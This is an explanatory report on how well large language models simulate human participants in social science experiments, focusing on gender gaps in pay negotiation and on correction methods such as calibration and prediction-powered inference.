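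Published results are an imperfect benchmark too. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers repeated 164 published social science studies with new or independent data. About half of the findings replicated, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. The models reproduced the published effects in Cui and colleagues' collection more often than new data reproduced those in this project, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two collections contain different studies. A model that agrees with a published result behaves as the paper reported, which is not always how people behave. If some of the published effects were too large, the models were even further from reality than the factor of two to three suggests.

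### Strong correlations and inflated effects

The best evidence for simulated samples comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

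It was even higher, at 0.90, for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. Memorization is a danger in other tests. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied between models. GPT-4's success with unpublished studies is good evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain its accuracy in predicting experiments.

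The published version of the Stanford study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also found strong correlations between predicted and actual effects, but GPT-4 systematically overestimated their size. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

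A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still overstate their size. If three real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is three times too large. Such a model would be useful for choosing the most effective of several messages, but less useful for estimating how many more women would ask for a higher salary after reading that message.

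These correlations also concern the effects of what people read, averaged over women and men, so they don't show how accurately GPT-4 reproduces differences between women and men who read the same thing. GPT-4 might predict fairly well how much a more generous offer reduces the share of people who ask, and still get the difference between Ms. Olson's and Mr. Olson's responses wrong.

### Results on gender

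In Cui and colleagues' study, the models replicated findings significantly less often on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. Tsinghua University describes the drop as sharp and attributes it partly to developers' safeguards. Even when the researchers told the models to ignore social norms, the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers. For example, if people in an experiment rated a woman less favorably than a man for asking for more pay, a model might rate both the same.

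That would be erasure of gender differences, while the survey benchmark mostly suggests exaggeration. Both can occur because gender enters the experiments and the surveys differently. Experiments on gender often vary the gender of someone the participants read about, so an unequal answer looks like discrimination and a cautious model may avoid it. In the surveys, sex is part of the respondent's own profile, and a stereotyped answer may not look objectionable. Because the sensitive category also includes race and ethics, its lower replication rate doesn't show how well the models did on gender alone.

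Field experiments, which researchers conduct in everyday settings rather than laboratories or surveys, provide similar evidence. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of published field experiments. According to a summary in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time across 319 experiments but was less accurate for those on gender. GPT-4 predicted the result of a whole study and didn't play its participants, so the lower accuracy suggests that it lacks some knowledge about gender, or doesn't use what it knows, even when nobody asks it to act as a woman.

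GPT-4 has done well in at least one experiment that involved gender at work. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* used a project in which people judged a male or female employee who reacted to a situation with or without anger, which resembles the research on backlash. The correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effects was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The results were unpublished at the time.

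However, the correlation covers 24 effects, some of which concern anger rather than gender. GPT-4 could have scored highly by correctly predicting that people dislike angry colleagues, while being less accurate about whether they judge angry women more harshly than angry men.

Simulated women have also scored higher than simulated men on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, as real women do. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* found this consistently when GPT-4o completed a personality questionnaire in six languages as people of different genders and backgrounds. Overall, though, the simulated gender differences only partly matched the real ones. Without a persona, GPT-4o's answers showed high emotional stability and a strong tendency to appear socially acceptable. If these traits carried over to the personas, both Olsons might be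 too calm and agreeable in a negotiation, even if the difference between them were realistic.

### Newer models and models trained to imitate people

Newer models don't necessarily reproduce the results of human experiments reliably. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 recent models on 12 well-known human studies. It used effects that later research with people had supported, which avoids much of the problem with unreliable published results. The studies included bargaining and trust games but no pay negotiations.

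One score estimates how often data from a model and data from people lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and in which direction. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 is complete agreement. A separate score for the size of effects was at most 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected if the simulated and human effects were unrelated. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored highest on both.

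When the researchers replaced GPT-5 Nano's demographic profiles with longer backstories, its agreement on conclusions rose from 0.54 to 0.59, but its agreement on the size of effects fell from 0.27 to 0.21. A detailed life story for Ms. Olson might therefore make the simulated gender gap more likely to have the right direction but less likely to have the right size.

Larger models sometimes replicate human experiments better than smaller ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, on nine experiments about business operations. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 replicated seven of them, while the smallest failed to replicate six. Nearly every model failed to replicate at least one. But in Chen and colleagues' surveys, larger models stereotyped at least as much as smaller ones. A more capable model may be better at recognizing which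 effect an experiment should produce but no better at representing how people differ.

A more promising approach is to train models on the answers of real participants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with data from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their two models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the distributions of their answers matched people's 12% and 13% better than GPT-4o's did. The training also reduced one measure of demographic bias by a modest 10.6%. This doesn't establish whether the simulated gender gap became more accurate, because a model can make men's and women's choices more alike than they really are.

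Researchers who test such models on pay negotiation will need human data that the models were not trained on. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) already uses some of the experiments in Cui and colleagues' collection as training data. A model trained on one of the negotiation studies described earlier could reproduce that study's gender gap perfectly and still mispredict how other women would respond to a job offer.

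## How biased simulation changes the result of a pay negotiation study, and how to correct it

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a sentence in a job ad saying that pay is negotiable can narrow the gender gap in negotiating. The employer compares a plain ad, which doesn't mention negotiation, with an explicit ad that includes the sentence. All figures for these two ads are invented. Among real applicants, 30% of men and 20% of women negotiate after reading the plain ad, and 35% of each do so after reading the explicit one. The sentence therefore closes the 10-point gap, much as a similar sentence closed the gap among job seekers in Leibbrandt and List's experiment.

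Now suppose the employer tests the ads on simulated applicants instead of real ones. The table shows what the employer would conclude from each of four models with different biases.

| | Gap, plain ad (points) | Gap, explicit ad (points) | Effect on the gap | Employer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | +10 | 0 | −10 | The sentence closes the gap |
| Adding model (10 points too many) | +20 | +10 | −10 | The sentence halves the gap |
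| Doubling model | +20 | 0 | −20 | The sentence closes a large gap |
| Fixed-gap model | +15 | +15 | 0 | The sentence does nothing |
| No-gap model | 0 | 0 | 0 | The sentence does nothing |

The adding model gives inaccurate results for both ads but correctly estimates the effect of the sentence. The fixed-gap and no-gap models have opposite biases, but either would lead the employer to drop a sentence that works.

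What matters for the effect is whether the distortion, D, changes from one ad to the other:

error in the effect = D for the explicit ad − D for the plain ad

This is 10 − 10 = 0 for the adding model, 0 − 10 = −10 for the doubling model, 15 − 5 = +10 for the fixed-gap model and 0 − (−10) = +10 for the no-gap model.

Hullman and colleagues describe a general version of this rule by Perkowski (2025), in which a simulated answer is the real answer plus a bias specific to the person, a bias specific to the version of the prompt, and noise. The personal bias cancels out when the same simulated people see both versions, but the prompt bias cancels out only if it is equal in both. For a gender gap, the prompt bias may change between the ads as long as it changes equally for women and men.

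All four biases are plausible. The doubling model resembles the inflated effects that models produced in replications of published experiments, and the no-gap model resembles GPT-4 when it invented workers with equal pay. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that real women gave videos higher scores than men did on a measure of how stimulating a message is, and that versions of Gemini and Qwen shrank this difference without erasing it. Both models also gave younger simulated viewers higher scores, although age made no significant difference among people, so the same model can shrink one group difference and invent another.

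### A close match can hide a wrong effect

An employer might check a model by comparing the overall share of its applicants who negotiate with the share among real people. The adding model could pass this test. If 35% of its men and 15% of its women negotiate after the plain ad, the overall share is 25%, the same as among real people. Hullman and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model's answers are too high by some amount for one group and too low by the same amount for the other. The average error is then zero, but the gap between the groups is wrong by twice that amount.

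Checking the gap only for the plain ad can be worse than not checking at all. The fixed-gap model is off by 5 points on that ad and the adding model by 10, so the employer would choose the fixed-gap model, even though only the adding model is right about the sentence.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found that something similar happens in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 climate messages or none. GPT-4o mini and two other small models simulated each person. The researchers chose prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had seen no message, which are often the only data available before an experiment.

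The prompt that matched best included the answers of six similar people, but it made estimates of the messages' effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Across countries, the realism of the answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the estimated effects (0.10).

The errors were largest for behavior, which was a task people could do to have trees planted. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with work on this task among real people (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's basic simulation. If the same thing happened in a pay negotiation, simulated women who felt uneasy about asking for more would rarely ask, while many real women might do so anyway.

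### When the ad changes the applicant

In a real experiment, an applicant's age and experience stay the same whichever ad she sees. A simulated applicant has only the characteristics in the prompt, and the model fills in the rest from the whole text, including the ad, so the characteristics it fills in can change with the ad. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this "user drift" in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In one of their examples, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. The model may simulate him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks more generally.

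A statement that pay is negotiable might similarly lead the model to simulate a more senior Ms. Olson, who would negotiate more often because of her seniority. If the same statement didn't change Mr. Olson, the simulated gap would shrink for a reason unrelated to how real women respond to the ad.

Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated people about traits that the experiment can't change, then comparing the answers between conditions:

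drift = ½ × sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer

Suppose 40% of simulated women have more than ten years' experience after the plain ad and 60% after the explicit one. The drift is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The drift will rarely be exactly zero, because two samples differ by chance. In a study of gender, the employer should calculate it separately for women and men.

Stating the drifting traits in the persona prompt is a partial remedy. Lin and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce bias when the traits were relevant to the situation, but less relevant traits reduced bias inconsistently and sometimes increased it. For the Olsons, stating their years of experience and whether they have another offer would probably help more than stating their hobbies.

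### Calibration

Calibration uses a smaller set of human answers to correct a simulated estimate. For a gender gap, the formula is:

corrected gap = simulated gap in the large sample + (human gap − simulated gap in the matched sample)

Suppose the employer uses the fixed-gap model to study the plain ad:

1. The model plays 20,000 applicants with varied profiles. The simulated gap is 15 points.
2. The employer shows the ad to a smaller random sample of real applicants from the same population. The human gap in this sample is 10 points.
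3. The model plays each of these real applicants, using their profiles. The simulated gap in this matched sample is 16 points.
4. The corrected gap is 15 + (10 − 16) = 9 points.

The model's general tendency to exaggerate cancels out. If it had added another 20 points to both simulated gaps, the answer would still be 35 + (10 − 36) = 9.

The answer is 9 rather than 10 because the simulated gap is a point larger in the matched sample than in the large one. This suggests that the employer happened to recruit a sample with a slightly larger gap than usual, so the human gap of 10 is probably a little too high.

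That adjustment is only as good as the model's predictions, so a newer version of the method, a form of prediction-powered inference, lets the researcher choose how much weight to give them:

corrected gap = human gap − λ × (simulated gap in the matched sample − simulated gap in the large sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula and gives 9. With λ = 0.5 it gives 9.5, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the model's predictions and gives 10. The researcher sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so useless predictions get a weight close to zero.

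Calibration requires that the real and simulated applicants represent the same population, or that the researcher weight them so that they do. The model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it. The study also needs enough people of each gender to measure the model's error for that gender. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single sample size is enough for every study, because the number needed depends on the subgroup and how much people's answers vary, among other things. Even when a study meets all these requirements, the correction is right only on average over many samples, so any one result can still be off.

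Each ad also needs its own human answers. If the employer recruited people only for the plain ad and applied the same correction of −6 points to the explicit ad, the corrected gap for the explicit ad would be 15 − 6 = 9 points, when the real gap is zero. The employer would find a 9-point gap for both ads and again conclude, with more confidence, that the sentence has no effect.

### How many participants it saves

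The saving depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a rule for estimating an average when the simulated sample is very large:

effective number of participants = actual number ÷ (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's predictions explain. If R² is 0.10, 1,000 participants give about as much precision as 1,111 would without the model, and if it is 0.40, they give about as much as 1,667 would.

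So far, simulated responses have only modestly reduced the need for human ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones provided at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another study, with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%.

The best direct evidence on gender gaps is less encouraging. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys. They estimated both the overall average and the difference between women and men of the same age, education and race.

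| Survey and model | Gain for the overall average | Gain for the gender difference |
|---|---|---|
| Health (GPT-5 mini) | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Opinions (GPT-5) | 2.8% | 1.3% |

A gain of 1.3% makes 1,000 participants as informative as 1,013. The surveys didn't cover pay negotiation. The model also received only basic facts about each person, such as age, job and income, so more detailed profiles might increase the gain.

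The formula shows why estimates of gender gaps are hard to improve with simulation. Suppose a persona prompt contains only "Ms." or "Mr." and the model gives every woman one probability of negotiating and every man another. The simulated gap is then the same in the matched sample as in the large one. If it is 15 points and the human gap is 10, the corrected gap is 15 + (10 − 15) = 10. This equals the human gap, so the simulation has added nothing. To reduce the number of human participants needed, a model has to predict which women negotiate and which men do. The Olson prompt varies only the title and surname, so it gives the model almost no information for that prediction.

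The employer needs even more people to find out whether the sentence changes the gap. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men for each ad, or 4,000 people in all, it would measure the 10-point effect to within about 5.6 points. A 13% gain would reduce this margin to 5.3 points, and a 1.3% gain would barely change it.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have recruited enough people to measure a model's bias might be satisfied with the human answers alone. For most studies of the gender gap in negotiating, they probably would be. Calibration is more attractive when participants are expensive, precision matters a lot and the model predicts individuals well. It may also help with new questions. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5 mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers to that question.

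A study with several questions can also divide its participants among them more efficiently. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes recruiting more people for the questions where the simulation's errors are hardest to predict, and using earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to estimate which questions those will be.

### Borrowing a correction from earlier experiments

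A company may want to learn the correction from its past experiments instead of recruiting participants. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports a test of this idea on news headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly chosen visitors. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on each headline. The test used 417 pairs of headlines in which only one of the two asked a question, according to the underlying paper, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026).

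The uncorrected predictions recovered 39% of the human effect, but in the replications of psychology experiments, models produced effects two to three times too large. A researcher therefore can't correct every simulated effect by dividing it by two.

A correction that assumed a straight-line relationship between predicted and actual clicks also failed, missing the human result by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible machine-learning methods came close enough that chance could explain the remaining difference.

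This approach works only if the predictions capture everything about the new treatment that matters to people, and if they relate to behavior the same way they did in past experiments. Spotify points out that nobody can verify these conditions for an untested treatment. A correction learned from ads about vacation time might not work for an ad about negotiating, particularly if gender affects only how people respond to the negotiating ad. If the model predicts the same behavior for Ms. and Mr. Olson after both ads, researchers can find the gender gap only in human data.

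### Personas built from measured traits

Another remedy is to describe simulated people by measured traits instead of relying on gender. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried this with the ultimatum game in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*. They gave GPT-4o the profiles of 1,000 real Americans, including 21 measured traits such as trust, altruism and aversion to risk. Compared with using no persona, this reduced the distance between simulated and human players by about 69% for responders but only 18% for proposers. The researchers think proposing is harder to simulate because it requires anticipating the other player's reaction. Asking for more pay also requires anticipating how the other person will react.

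The personas included gender, but Kitadai and colleagues report no separate results for women and men. The traits and the human game results also came from different groups of people, so the study can't show whether each simulated person behaved like the real one.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, compared people with their own digital twins in 19 preregistered studies. They built each twin from a person's answers to 500 questions and mostly used GPT-4.1. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged about 0.2, higher than for personas based only on demographic facts. But the detailed personas weren't significantly more accurate for individuals, and they didn't improve estimates of the population's average. Those estimates were about as far off as the average of ten randomly chosen people would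 be.

More detail therefore helps to tell people apart, which is useful for calibration, but it doesn't reliably correct an average or a gap. Even the benefit for calibration would be small, because a correlation of 0.2 means an R² of 0.04. With calibration, 1,000 participants would be about as informative as 1,042 without it.

A simulation can also count the same gender difference twice. If the real women in a sample are more cautious than the men, their risk scores already reflect that difference. Adding "Ms." to the prompt may make the simulated women more cautious still. A researcher can test for this by switching the title and keeping every trait the same.

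Removing gender would avoid the double counting but could erase part of the real gap. Women may hesitate because they expect employers to penalize them for asking, and a risk score gives the model no information about this penalty.

### More wordings, more models and a fixed version

Running a study with several prompts and models can reveal that a result depends on a particular wording, but it doesn't show which result is right. Models can agree because they share a bias. In the audits of salary advice, for example, four models from four companies all recommended higher salaries for men.

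Averaging the models has a similar weakness. The four invented models average a gap of 13.75 points for the plain ad and 6.25 for the explicit one, an effect of −7.5. This is fairly close to the real −10, but only because the models' errors partly cancel out. Averaging just the fixed-gap and no-gap models gives a gap of 7.5 points for both ads, which is close to the real gap for the plain ad but makes the sentence appear to have no effect.

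Prompts that ask for fairness aren't a reliable fix either, as the experiments with simulated employers showed. They could erase an exaggerated gender gap instead of reducing it to its real size.

Some differences between answers are random noise. Spotify recommends averaging several predictions for each case, because noise can make a calibrated effect look too small. Averaging does not remove consistent bias.

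A fixed model version makes a study easier to repeat, but it also preserves whatever bias that version has. Spotify warns that a correction may no longer be valid six months later, even for the same model. An employer who calibrated GPT-4o would need new human answers, or at least the original participants' profiles and answers, to calibrate its replacement.

### Simulation as a pilot

A more cautious approach is to use simulation only for planning. The employer could simulate many versions of the ad, pick the most promising and test those on real people. Li and Ji recommend limiting uncalibrated effect estimates to this kind of screening. A mistake here does less harm, because nobody treats the simulated result as a finding.

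Using the model to select sentences can still waste most of the budget. Suppose 10 of 100 possible sentences would narrow the gap, and the model detects 60% of the sentences that work but wrongly finds an effect for 70% of those that don't. These rates are within the ranges that Cui and colleagues found for interactions and for null results. The model would select 6 sentences that work and 63 that don't. About 9% of the selected sentences would work, compared with 10% if the employer chose at random.

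Ranking the sentences by the size of their simulated effects might work better, but small differences in rank would mean little. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects, and many gender gaps in negotiation are also small.

Screening can also discard good ideas. An employer who screened with either the fixed-gap model or the no-gap model would reject the sentence that closes the real gap, and would never learn of the mistake because no real applicant would see the ad.

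A safer use of simulated participants is to look for flaws in a study's questions. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that has 50 varied personas work through a draft study, then checks their written reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. The simulated answers don't have to be accurate, because an ambiguous question is a problem whoever points it out. The researchers report that the tool produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than human pilots did, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful, though that doesn't show that the revised studies produced better data.

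In a pay study, such a tool might flag "Did you negotiate?" as ambiguous. One applicant might count a polite email asking whether the salary is flexible, while another might count only a specific counteroffer. If women and men tend to use "negotiate" differently, the survey will show a gap in negotiating even where their behavior is the same.

The personas could still mislead the researcher about gender. A model that relies on stereotypes may suggest misunderstandings that few real women would have, and one that erases gender differences may miss real misunderstandings. The researcher can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed problem could spoil the main study, so it is still worth asking a few real women and men how they understood each question.
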